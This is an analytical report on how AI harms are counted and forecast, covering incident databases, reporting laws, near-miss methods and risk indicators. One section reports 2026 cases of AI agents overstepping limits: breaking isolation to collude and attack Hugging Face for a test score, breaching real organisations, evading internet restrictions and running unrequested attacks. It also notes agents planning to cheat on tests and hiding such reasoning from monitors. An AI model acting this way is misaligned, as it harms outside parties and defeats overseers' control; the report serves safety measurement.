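A harm is counted only if it passes all six stages (detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope), so the losses at each stage multiply. If 80% of harms passed each stage, only 26% would be counted. If 90% passed each stage, 53% would be counted, and the count would roughly double without any change in the amount of harm. Some kinds of harm are also more likely to be counted than others. A robotaxi injuring a pedestrian on a city street is likely to pass all six stages, while an algorithm slightly underpaying a million people could easily go undetected.

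### Self-driving cars in the news and in official records

California requires every company that tests autonomous vehicles on its public roads to report collisions within ten days and to report its mileage every year. Researchers can therefore compare a list based on news with one that companies must supply by law. Abraham and colleagues compared the 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database from July 2014 to February 2025 with the state's collision reports from January 2019 onwards.

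The database never had more than four incidents in a month, while the state received up to 22 collision reports. The monthly figures were barely related, with a correlation of 0.123, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell in perfect proportion and 0 that they had no linear relationship. Because reports arrived after an average delay of 170 days, the comparison was repeated with one record shifted by up to six months in either direction. The highest correlation this gave was 0.199, which was still too weak to distinguish from chance.

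Abraham and colleagues then sorted each month of each record into one of six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated", according to the level of incidents and whether it was rising. The records' phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, is the improvement on chance divided by the largest improvement possible. Here it is (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097), or 0.062, on a scale where 0 means no agreement beyond chance and 1 means complete agreement.

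The database recorded no incidents in 46 months, more than half of the period compared, although Abraham and colleagues say that California had at least one collision every month. The paper gives the length of the comparison as 85 months, but its stated dates span 74, and it elsewhere gives zero as the lowest monthly number of collisions. Correcting these inconsistencies would probably change the exact figures but is unlikely to make such a weak relationship strong.

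The most worrying disagreement followed an October 2023 crash in which a robotaxi run by Cruise struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her along the road. Cruise suspended its operations, and its collisions in the state's record fell to almost zero. Yet the measure based on news was higher in the next six months than in the six before. The rise was small enough to be chance, but the measure should have fallen, because the suspension had removed a large part of the danger.

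The comparison is somewhat unfair to the database. Its 75 cases include some involving Teslas with a human driver supervising, some outside California, and a few that were not collisions, such as a complaint that Tesla had misled customers about what its cars could do. The state's reports also include scrapes too minor to make the news. A news-based count might therefore track serious crashes better, but the study did not test those separately. The database's severity ratings would not have helped much, because they concern national security and none of the 75 cases has the top rating, though some were fatal.

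Companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California between December 2020 and November 2024, according to their mileage reports. The database has 39 incidents from the same period, or 1.67 per million miles. The number of incidents stayed flat while the rate per mile fell slightly. Abraham and colleagues suggest that the growth in driving, rather than worsening safety, explains the number of incidents. They may be right, but a decline that strong in the rate would appear by chance about 27% of the time, so the data do not show that the cars became safer.

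### Deepfakes and the case for expert panels

Abraham and colleagues studied deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, recordings or videos made with AI, as an example of a harm with no official count to check against. They took 296 incidents from the AI Incident Database, from March 2017 to September 2025. As a measure of exposure, they added up the stars that eight popular deepfake tools had received on GitHub, a site for sharing code where programmers give stars to projects they like. Each star lost half its weight every two years. They also adjusted for the number of Google searches for "deepfake", to allow for changes in public attention.

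The raw count stayed near zero through 2022 and surged in 2023. After the adjustments, the jump came earlier, in March 2022, and the level stayed above average for the remaining 43 months. The result held when the half-life of the stars and several other settings were changed. But none of those changes tests whether stars measure exposure well. Stars show what interests programmers, not how many fakes people make or how many victims they target. If fraudsters switched to commercial apps, exposure would grow without adding stars, and the adjusted level would rise even if each fake did no more harm than before. Abraham and colleagues accept that their results describe reporting relative to the tools available, not the risk per use.

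The researchers' formal rules put the later months in the phase "endemic and mitigated". The researchers relabelled those months "endemic and unmitigated" because nobody had shown that any outside intervention had lastingly reduced the danger. The two labels suggest opposite conclusions about whether controls are working, and the statistics were not enough to decide between them.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments had to act on incomplete case counts, so public-health agencies used them to judge which phase an outbreak had reached. Abraham and colleagues want panels of experts to do the same for AI harms, using incident databases as one source among several. People already treat the databases as if someone had made such a judgement. Four days after a blog post for the AI Incident Database described deepfake fraud as "a default business model", The Guardian reported that a "study"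 had found such fraud on an industrial scale.

There is little evidence that panels would do better. Abraham and colleagues read the database's reports on self-driving cars themselves instead of convening a panel. They excluded Teslas and picked out three turning points: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, Cruise's arrival in June 2022 and its departure in October 2023. They say this identified two of the most important breaks in the state's collision record. The closest breaks came in December 2021 and August 2023, so the matches are rough, and the researchers already had the state's record when they made them. They also concede that their turning points mark changes in how many cars were on the road rather than in how dangerous each car was.

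Still, the argument is plausible, because anyone who followed the industry would have known that Cruise had stopped driving and would not have mistaken the burst of news for a rise in danger. A fair test would give the news reports to several independent panels who had not seen the official figures, then check whether the panels agreed with one another and with the collision record. This test is possible only with an official record, but panels would be most useful where none exists.

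### Incidents per unit of use

Car insurers can look up deaths per mile driven. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), Trout, Koyejo and colleagues tried to build a similar rate for AI from public data. The sources count such different things that no one could combine them into a rate, so the team asked only which had grown faster between 2023 and 2025, incidents or use.

Their incident index averages four series, each set to 1 in 2023 where data for that year exist:

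- incidents involving generative AI in the AI Incident Database
- OpenAI's figures on content moderation and on reports of child sexual abuse material
- Anthropic's figures on banned accounts and on the same kind of reports
- lawsuits over generative AI

The usage index averages the number of ChatGPT and Gemini users, the number of messages sent to ChatGPT, the number of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) and companies' spending on access to models. Spending counts twice to balance the consumer figures. By 2025 the incident index had risen to 3.77 and the usage index to 19.26. Incidents per unit of use had therefore fallen by about 80%, to 19.6% of the 2023 level (3.77/19.26).

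Trout and colleagues checked whether any one source was responsible for the fall in incidents per use. Leaving out each series in turn gave a 2025 ratio between 11.2% and 30.9%, so the fall was always steep. When they left out two series at a time, the ratio still fell in 35 of 36 combinations. The exception was leaving out both the database and the lawsuits, which raised the incident index to about 146. They attribute this to gaps in the companies' 2023 figures, which seems right. But this exception also means the companies' figures can't support the conclusion on their own, and the result relies on news stories and lawsuits.

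Those tests can't detect a bias that several sources share. Trout and colleagues suspect that the database misses a growing share of incidents because journalists lose interest as AI becomes routine. If the share of harms recorded had fallen by 80% everywhere, the ratio would have fallen by 80% without any improvement in safety. Lost interest probably explains some of the drop but is unlikely to explain all of it.

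The choice of denominator also matters. Newer models often work through a problem at length before they answer, which can use many times as many tokens per question, and Google also runs AI on ordinary searches. Harm per token can therefore fall sharply while harm per question stays the same. In the only comparison within a single company, OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025 while messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by only about 12%. That is far less than 80%, though it probably understates the progress because it covers one year instead of two and OpenAI may have become better at catching violations.

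Trout and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their index. It has only three annual points, too few for a statistical test of the trend. It counts harms that occurred together with attempts that companies stopped and accusations that no court had decided. It measures consumer use better than the business use that most interests insurers. It also omits the size of losses, a serious gap because the worst cases seem to be growing. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy. In 2025 the solar company Wolf River Electric was suing Google over false claims in an AI search result, which it said had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. That year, families were also bringing wrongful-death suits against chatbot companies. If incidents per use fall by 80% but the average incident costs more than five times as much, the expected loss per use rises.

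The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company led the report and did the analysis. The report urges insurers to develop cover for AI agents worth billions of dollars by 2030, and the company stands to gain if they do. A falling incident rate would help persuade insurers to enter the market, and rising severity would help persuade customers to buy. This is a good reason for somebody without a stake in the market to repeat the analysis, but not a reason to dismiss the findings, particularly as the company published its method and most of the objections above.

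The most likely reading is that everyday misuse and error became less common per use, by an amount that nobody knows.

### Safer per use, more harm in total

Even if the 80% fall were exactly right, the total number of incidents would have risen almost fourfold. When use grows faster than safety improves, total harm rises even though harm per use falls.

In one example, Mengesha and colleagues estimated how often AI chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when people in the United States came to them for support. They estimated that people had about 4 million of these support conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The share with a harmful response fell from 60% to 33%, but the number of harmful responses rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million.

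The estimates are rough. OpenAI had said that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and had published test results showing how often its models responded well. Mengesha and colleagues took those results to mean that 60% of responses were undesirable until July 2025, then 20%, and 8% from October. They applied the figures to every chatbot on the market. The tests used conversations that OpenAI called challenging, so the share of bad responses in ordinary ones was probably lower, and other companies' chatbots may not have improved at the same pace. After allowing for errors of up to a factor of two, the team estimated a 59% probability that use had grown and harm per use had fallen, a 10% probability that both had grown, and a 32% probability that the data could not show a clear trend.

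The incident databases were of little help. In the OECD's monitor, the number of matching entries mostly followed the amount of news coverage. It rose from eight for 2024 to 77 for 2025, but after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

The harm per conversation is the relevant figure for someone deciding whether to talk to a chatbot about their troubles, but a health service deciding how many counsellors to hire needs the total. The total also matters most for catastrophes, because even one would do unacceptable harm.

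### What the reporting laws add

Governments can require companies to disclose incidents that would otherwise stay private. Eight of the nine safety-critical industries that Wei and Heim studied, including aviation and nuclear power, have reporting systems beyond independent databases. Such systems have only recently begun to appear for general-purpose AI.

Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems must report serious incidents to national authorities. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers have two days to report infrastructure disruption, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report the rest. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk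 systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026), so Article 73 will probably produce few reports before then. Article 55 separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

California's law, SB 53, applies to a handful of frontier developers and has a higher threshold. Sidhu and colleagues list four kinds of "critical safety incident" that those developers must report:

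- theft of, tampering with or other unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

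Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Deception is the only item on the list that counts even if no one was harmed, so it could give a warning before a disaster. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, adopts California's definition. An earlier version set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage.

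Published accounts differ on whether other jurisdictions require reports of AI incidents. Mengesha and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that none did. Wei and Heim had already, in November 2025, listed China and South Korea as having such rules, although the Chinese rule they describe concerns illegal content more than accidents.

These laws help most with disclosure, because a company that keeps a reportable incident to itself now breaks the law. They help much less with detection, because companies can't report incidents that nobody has noticed. They also do little to inform the public. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the EU has no duty to combine or publish the reports, and neither California nor New York requires public disclosure.

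California's rules for self-driving cars are better for measuring risk than its rules for frontier AI. Car companies must report both minor and serious collisions, along with the miles driven. Frontier developers report only extreme events and do not have to say how much people use their models. Most years should therefore produce very few reports or none, and several years without a report would prove little if nobody knows how much the models were used. A law designed to measure risk would cover smaller harms and require usage figures, such as the number of tasks that agents carry out.

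Wei and Heim also warn about using one reporting system both to punish harm and to learn about it. A company that expects a fine for each incident will report as few as it can, so a system meant to punish tends to be a poor source of information. Most industries that want to do both run separate systems.

### Why better detection first raises the count

When a reporting law works, the number of recorded incidents should go up. Companies can disclose more almost immediately, but they need months or years to use the reports to make their systems safer. In the last row of the table of invented numbers, actual harms fall by half, but the count triples because the share recorded rises from 10% to 60%.

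The number of incidents a company reports depends partly on how hard it looks for them. In 2023, Anthropic made no reports of child sexual abuse material to the American centre that collects them. It began making reports later. The zero for 2023 doesn't show that nobody had tried to misuse its models. Trout and colleagues note that companies which spend more on detection find more violations, so a careful developer can look worse than a negligent one. A regulator that ranked companies by the number of incidents they reported would reward them for looking less hard.

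One way to tell better reporting from greater danger is to keep the old measure running unchanged beside the new one for a few years. A jump in only one of them points to a change in reporting. Another way is to check how severe the additional incidents are. Deaths and large losses were already hard to hide, so if better detection caused the rise in incidents, most of the additional ones should be minor.

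Comparing two separate lists of incidents can also help estimate how many both have missed. Suppose a hotline for users records 60 incidents, companies report 50, and ten appear on both lists. The hotline recorded ten of the companies' 50, or a fifth. If it recorded a fifth of all incidents, there were about 300, of which the two lists together included 100. Epidemiologists call this capture–recapture, after a method for counting wild animals. It assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. Dramatic incidents tend to reach both, so the true total is usually higher than the estimate. The method would work badly with the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, because both draw their cases from the news and so miss many of the same ones.

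## What near misses and small accidents say about large ones

Even a complete list of small AI incidents would be poor evidence about catastrophes unless the causes of small harms can also produce very large ones. Researchers in industrial safety have argued about that connection for almost a century.

### Heinrich's triangle

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, published figures on workplace accidents. For every accident that caused a major injury, he counted 29 that caused minor injuries and 300 that caused none. Safety managers draw these numbers as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many assumed that the ratio was fixed and that a factory could expect to halve its deaths by halving its minor accidents. If AI worked the same way, developers could track the danger of catastrophe by counting chatbot mistakes.

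Heinrich's data are no longer available, and his definitions of major and minor injuries are unclear. Small accidents outnumber large ones at most companies, but the ratio varies. Even a steady ratio would not prove that small and large accidents have the same causes, or that preventing the small ones would prevent the large ones.

One of the most detailed tests comes from American mines, which must report events such as explosions and roof falls even when nobody gets hurt. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich’s Safety Triangle*, followed 27,446 mines from 2000 to 2012 to see whether a mine's lesser incidents in one year predicted a death there in the next. The table gives the factor by which each additional incident multiplied the odds of a death.

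| Incident in the previous year | Considered alone | Allowing for hours worked and the other incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted working days | 1.10 | 1.01 (could be chance) |
| Injury that needed treatment but cost no working days | 1.19 | 1.01 (could be chance) |
| Reportable event with no injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Much of the first column reflects the size of the mines. Large mines have more incidents of every kind, and doubling the hours worked raised the odds of a death by about 70%. Once Yorio and Moore allowed for mine size, ordinary injuries no longer predicted deaths, but events that injured nobody still did. About three quarters of those events were falls of rock from the roof or the working face, which could easily have killed someone. Such a near miss seems to be better evidence about deaths than a sprained ankle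 that kept a miner off work for two days.

The study does not support a fixed ratio. Yorio and Moore calculate from the first column that it takes about 83 events without injury to raise the risk as much as one disabling injury. But odds ratios multiply, so the first column gives about 25, and the second gives about 16. The results also changed when they sorted injuries by the number of working days lost. They conclude that a mine with fewer small incidents should expect fewer deaths, but that the proportion is unknown. That seems fair as a forecast but is weaker as advice, because a well-run mine may have fewer of both for reasons that a campaign against small injuries would not reproduce.

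Other industries give the triangle even less support. In *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (Flight Safety Foundation, 2000), Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang compared major American airlines from 1990 to early 1996. Airlines with more nonfatal incidents and accidents had slightly lower death risks for passengers, with correlations between −0.10 and −0.34. With so few airlines and fatal crashes, these correlations could easily be chance, but the triangle predicts clearly positive ones. From the early 1970s to the mid-1980s, the reported rate of incidents and accidents doubled while the risk of death fell by two thirds. More thorough reporting may explain part of that difference.

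*The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) examined the most common injury statistic in American industry, the number of recordable injuries per 200,000 hours worked. In data from ten construction companies, the paper found no association between this rate and deaths. It also found that 96–98% of the variation in the rate was random. A company with one injury in 200,000 hours has a 95% confidence interval for its rate of 0.18 to 5.66, so a second injury the next year is no reason to think its safety has got worse.

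The construction study covered only ten companies, with so few deaths that it could have missed a modest association. An industry alliance paid for the work. The reported total of 3.26 trillion hours worked would require about 100 million full-time workers a year, so at least that figure must be wrong. The finding about randomness is easier to trust because anyone can reproduce the confidence intervals from the rule for rare events.

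Researchers increasingly explain the pattern by the amount of energy involved. Tripping on a flat floor will rarely kill a worker, however often it happens, but a first slip at the edge of a roof may be fatal. A small event is informative when it could realistically lead to a large one.

### The explosion at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent and its vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring more than 170. BP appointed an outside panel, chaired by the former US secretary of state James Baker, to examine safety at its five American refineries.

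The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) found that BP had significantly reduced personal accidents, such as slips, falls and vehicle crashes, which usually hurt one person at a time. BP took its improving injury rates as a sign that it was also managing process safety, which means preventing the leaks, excess pressure and equipment failures that lead to fires and explosions. It was wrong, because the two kinds of accident have different causes, and training workers to hold the handrail, for example, doesn't stop pipes from corroding.

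BP also had better evidence than injury rates. The Texas City refinery had two other fatal incidents in 2004. BP tracked some measures of process safety, but the panel thought BP had not understood or accepted what they implied. Equipment inspections were overdue, and auditors kept finding the same faults. Managers combined figures from different refineries as they passed them up, so senior executives could not see which refinery had a problem. The panel also thought staff had probably reported too few near misses.

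The panel was instructed not to investigate the cause of the explosion, so its report can't establish that better measurements would have prevented it. But the panel found similar weaknesses at all five refineries, including the four that had not had an explosion. A refinery can go years without a major accident while its equipment deteriorates, and the panel warned that "people can forget to be afraid" during such a period.

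An AI developer could repeat BP's mistake by treating everyday reliability as a measure of catastrophic risk. Users are better off if its chatbot invents fewer facts each year, but the developer has to measure separately whether an agent can get out of a restricted test environment.

### Measuring the barriers against large accidents

In 2006, the UK's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, published HSG254, a guide to process-safety indicators. It advises companies to identify their most important barriers against a major accident and measure each in two ways. For an alarm that sounds when a tank is too full, a company might record the share of alarm tests that staff carried out on time and the number of times the tank still went above its safe level.

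Comparing the two measures is useful because one can be good while the other is bad. If staff do every test on time and the tank still overfills, they are probably testing the wrong thing. If they skip half the tests and the tank has never overfilled, the company has probably been lucky.

The Baker panel asked BP to help develop a common set of indicators for the whole industry. In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute, or API, published a standard with four tiers. The last column of the table gives a possible version of each tier for AI agents.

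| Tier | What a refinery counts | Possible equivalent for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases of dangerous material with serious consequences, or above a high threshold | An agent causes serious damage outside the company |
| 2 | Smaller releases | An agent gets into an outside system and does little damage |
| 3 | Demands on safety systems, such as a relief valve opening | A monitor stops an agent that is trying to leave its test environment |
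| 4 | Failures of routine discipline, such as overdue inspections | Nobody checked the test environment before a run |

API's tiers look like Heinrich's triangle, with few events at the top and many at the bottom. Unlike Heinrich's levels, they all concern the same danger, the escape of hazardous material, and exclude unrelated injuries such as twisted ankles. Companies publish figures for the first two tiers and mostly use the others internally. This is understandable because sites define the lower tiers differently, but it leaves outsiders with the least data on the measures that change earliest. The lower tiers are also easier to manipulate, since a manager can clear a list of overdue inspections by doing them carelessly.

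### Giving each near miss a probability

Even near misses that involve the same danger differ in how close they came to disaster. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and they found the open valve after about 20 minutes. In March 1979 much the same thing happened at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. That reactor had been running at 97% power, and about half of its core melted.

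The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up its accident sequence precursor programme in 1979 to find and rank such warnings. For each event, its analysts estimate the conditional probability of core damage, the chance that a similar event would go on to damage the reactor's core. They count equipment that failed as failed, but assign equipment that worked its usual chance of failing, because it might not work next time.

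Suppose a plant loses outside power, but a backup generator starts and nothing else goes wrong. If the generator fails one time in ten, and the steam-driven pump behind it also fails one time in ten, the conditional probability of core damage is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. (Real equipment is more reliable.) The programme calls an event a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. In 2002 inspectors at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The analysts estimated the conditional probability of core damage at about six in a thousand.

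Adding these probabilities gives an estimate of the expected number of accidents. For ten precursors at 1% each, that is 0.1 expected accidents, with a 9.6% chance of at least one. By the rule of three, the clean record alone is consistent with up to three expected accidents. The estimate from near misses is 30 times lower than that limit and doesn't require waiting for an accident.

### Objections to adding up near misses

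Adding the probabilities can count the same danger twice. If the plant just described loses power 100 times, the generator fails on average in ten of them, and the pump then fails in one of those ten, so the expected number of accidents is one. But an analyst who scores each event as it happened will give 1% to the 90 in which the generator worked and 10% to the ten in which it failed. The total is 0.9 + 1.0 = 1.9, nearly double the right answer. The error arises because the analyst raises the score when the generator fails but doesn't lower it when the generator works. Giving credit for every success would be no better, since every near miss would then score zero. The total is correct if the analyst always scores at the same stage, for example when the power fails.

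The total can also be too low because it leaves out accidents that give no warning. As with software and AI agents, multiplying failure rates also understates the risk when one cause can defeat several barriers. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut the outside power and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the backup generators. A risk model that omits a shared cause will underrate every near miss in which that cause could have mattered, and adding up more near misses will not correct the error.

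After a near miss, engineers usually fix the part that failed, so last year's total should overstate next year's danger. A few large scores can also dominate the total. One event at 50% outweighs 49 events at 1%, and analysts can disagree about that one event by a factor of ten.

These objections make the total a rough estimate, but the scores still help analysts decide which near misses deserve attention and whether the danger is rising. Errors in the method matter less when analysts compare two years scored the same way.

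### Why people can learn the wrong lesson

An organisation also has to react sensibly to its near misses, and experiments suggest that people often don't. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), asked people to judge the manager of a space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission either succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. People rated the lucky manager much as they rated the successful one, and better than the one whose mission failed.

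In another experiment, people had to decide whether to drive a simulated Mars rover through bad weather. Those who learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive on. Everyone had been told the odds of damage, so the earlier escapes should not have changed their decisions. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that a near miss can make a danger feel smaller even when people know the odds are the same.

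Real managers rarely know the odds of an accident, so a clean record gives them some evidence of safety. This makes it harder to say when their growing confidence is a mistake. The mistake is clearest when they can see that luck prevented an accident, as it did at Davis-Besse in 1977, when the reactor happened to be running at low power.

Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin later found that the effect depends on how people interpret the event. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), they used scenarios about hurricanes and deep-water oil drilling. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur took more risk afterwards. When the description showed that a disaster had almost happened, people became more willing to protect themselves. Most of the choices were hypothetical, so the effect may be weaker when someone's job or home is at stake.

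People who write incident reports have a good deal of influence, because the same event can be accurately described as "no customer data was lost" or "one more step would have exposed customer data", and the two descriptions are likely to lead to different decisions. Always choosing the more frightening description would exaggerate the danger of events that a reliable safeguard stopped. A good report explains what prevented the harm and how likely it is to do so again.

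### AI agents that exceeded their limits in 2026

Mature high-risk industries systematically record near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for doing so with AI. The publicly known events are mostly ones that developers disclosed or victims noticed, so they may not be typical. Several of the cases from 2026 were both incidents and near misses, because agents got into systems they had no right to enter and that access could have led to much greater harm.

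An accident may stay small because a safeguard stopped the AI agent, which is some evidence that the safeguard works. It may also stay small by chance, in which case the next one may be worse. If the agent stopped because it had achieved its aim, the outcome next time depends on the next agent's aim.

In the largest case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July while taking a test of their hacking ability. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked.

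The agents' limited aims explain why the harm was small better than OpenAI's monitoring does. The agents apparently wanted information about a test, and somebody who broke in to steal or destroy data could have done far more damage. The monitoring did not limit the harm, because according to OpenAI's technical report, the company found only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. That was a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

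The incident is alarming because hundreds of agents escaped their isolation and attacked another company for a test score, so agents with a more ambitious goal might do something much worse. It can also be read as reassuring, because the agents had a narrow purpose and investigators could reconstruct much of what they did. The alarming reading is more convincing, because the narrow purpose came from the test and OpenAI had not designed it as a safeguard.

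Evidence about an agent's aims is also fragile. Ezell and colleagues describe an earlier OpenAI evaluation in which an agent's chain of thought included a plan to cheat by skipping tests of its code. But they cite evidence that penalising a model for such thoughts can teach it to hide its bad behaviour. Investigators may then wrongly conclude that the agent's aims were harmless.

Anthropic's cases seem to depend more on chance. On 30 July the company disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). One of the models published malicious software that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic had mistakenly set up the tests without the barrier meant to separate the models from the outside world.

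The reassuring explanation is that the models mistook real organisations for part of the exercise. If so, correcting the setup should prevent most repeats, but it would not show what the models would do if they knew that a target was real. Even so, the number of systems affected would have depended on who happened to install the software, and with a more popular program or a few more days it might have been much larger than 15. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, which suggests that the first three were not a single piece of bad luck.

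On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got around a restriction on internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), and then paused other work on its most capable models. This can be read as reassuring, because a second barrier held after the first failed. But it is worrying that the first failed two months after the attack on Hugging Face, when OpenAI had good reason to check it. The agent's use of its access was also fairly harmless, so the event did not test whether OpenAI would have stopped something worse in time.

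Simulations can supply a known number of attempts, which these real events lack. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulated environment before its release, with OpenAI's filters against cyberattacks switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its assignment. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The test resembles the nuclear analysts' method, because the testers treated one barrier as failed and measured what happened next. The attacks were not near misses in the ordinary sense, because the simulation guaranteed that no outsider came to harm.

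If the filters would have stopped nine such attacks in ten, the rate with the filters on would be about 3%. That would be reassuring, but someone would need to measure how well the filters work against attacks that the agent starts by itself. More alarmingly, the rate was more than four times as high in the newer model, so the filters would have to become much better to keep the danger at the same level. A model might also behave differently if it recognised the simulation as a test, so the rate in real use could be higher or lower.

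Nobody can yet estimate, as nuclear analysts would, how likely each of the real events of 2026 was to become a catastrophe. Suppose one person thinks each of five events had a 1 in 1,000 chance, and another thinks it was 1 in 20. The first expects 0.005 catastrophes and the second expects 0.25, although they agree on every recorded fact. Disclosing more events would not bring their estimates much closer. Developers could narrow the gap by rerunning the events in simulation, giving the agents different goals, and recording how often each remaining barrier fails.

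## Leading indicators and tracked levels

A developer that knows how often each of its barriers fails can judge how close it is to a disaster without waiting for one, and can check again next month to see whether it has become safer. Scientists did this for the ozone layer by measuring chlorine, and refineries do it by testing their alarms. A tracked level is the current value of such a quantity, measured repeatedly over time.

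The risk of catastrophe from AI depends on at least five levels: how dangerous the most capable models are, who can use them, how strong the safeguards are, how quickly somebody notices when a safeguard fails, and whether regulators and outside testers have the staff and legal powers to respond. These levels combine more like a product than a sum. A model that could help criminals shut down a hospital is much less dangerous while criminals can't use it, so a change in access can matter as much as a change in capability.

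EA Crux Project's *AI Transition Model*, part of the Longterm Wiki, recommends treating factors like these as parameters, each with a level and a trend. For example, people usually describe the erosion of trust as a risk to prevent. If they instead treat trust as a quantity that AI can raise or lower, they can ask how high it is now and whether a policy changed it. This is mostly a change of vocabulary and doesn't supply any numbers, but it lets people see whether a policy succeeded or failed within a year, even if no catastrophe was expected before 2040.

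In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) go further and propose that a program continually estimate the risk itself, as a hidden quantity, from how an AI system behaves. They prove guarantees under stated assumptions and work through an illustrative example, but concede that behaviour alone may not reveal which part of a system the risk comes from.

### Pairing a measure of danger with a measure of control

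*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) borrows two kinds of indicator from older industries. A key risk indicator is a measurable stand-in for danger, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks. A key control indicator is a measurable stand-in for the strength of the safeguards, such as the number of conversations each month in which a user gets around them. Each risk threshold is paired with a control threshold. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must meet its own, and if it can't, the developer must pause development until it can.

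The thresholds follow from a risk tolerance, which is the most risk anyone is willing to accept. In a hypothetical example, if a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, its developer must protect it from theft to "level 3" on a published security scale. This requirement is meant to keep the chance of causing $500 million in damage below 1% a year. Any two of the tolerance, the capability and the safeguards determine the third. Campos and colleagues point out that few safeguards exist for the most serious risks, so in practice developers would mostly have to adjust capability.

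They distinguish between containment controls, which make it harder for someone to steal a model or for the model to escape; deployment controls, which make it harder to misuse; and assurance, which is positive evidence that a model capable of great harm will not cause it. In early 2025, nobody had shown how to provide strong assurance for a large language model. Developers should also track dangers outside the company, such as criminals' growing use of AI, because a safeguard that is good enough today may not be next year, even if the model stays the same.

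The weak point is the link between the indicator and the harm. Campos and colleagues would ask experts, for instance, which hacking task a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company by ten percentage points. The experts have few past cases to check these guesses against, and Campos and colleagues admit that quantifying the link is still difficult. An explicit number is still easier to correct than a promise to avoid "severe" risk, because other people can see what it assumes.

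Companies have adopted little of this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. None reached 25% on defining a risk tolerance. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so unsolved technical problems do not fully explain the low scores. Some of the same people wrote both the framework and the scorecard, so companies' low scores by its standards are unsurprising. The scores also measure what companies have written down, which may differ from what they do.

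### Two developers with the same clean record

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, each had no serious incidents last year. Their agents tried to get into outside systems equally often, but Alder's barriers were better.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents last year | 0 | 0 |
| Attempts by agents to enter outside systems | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share that get past the first barrier | 2% | 10% |
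| Share of those that the monitor misses | 5% | 10% |
| Chance that a missed attempt causes serious harm | 5% | 5% |
| Expected serious incidents a year | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Chance of a clean year | 95% | 61% |

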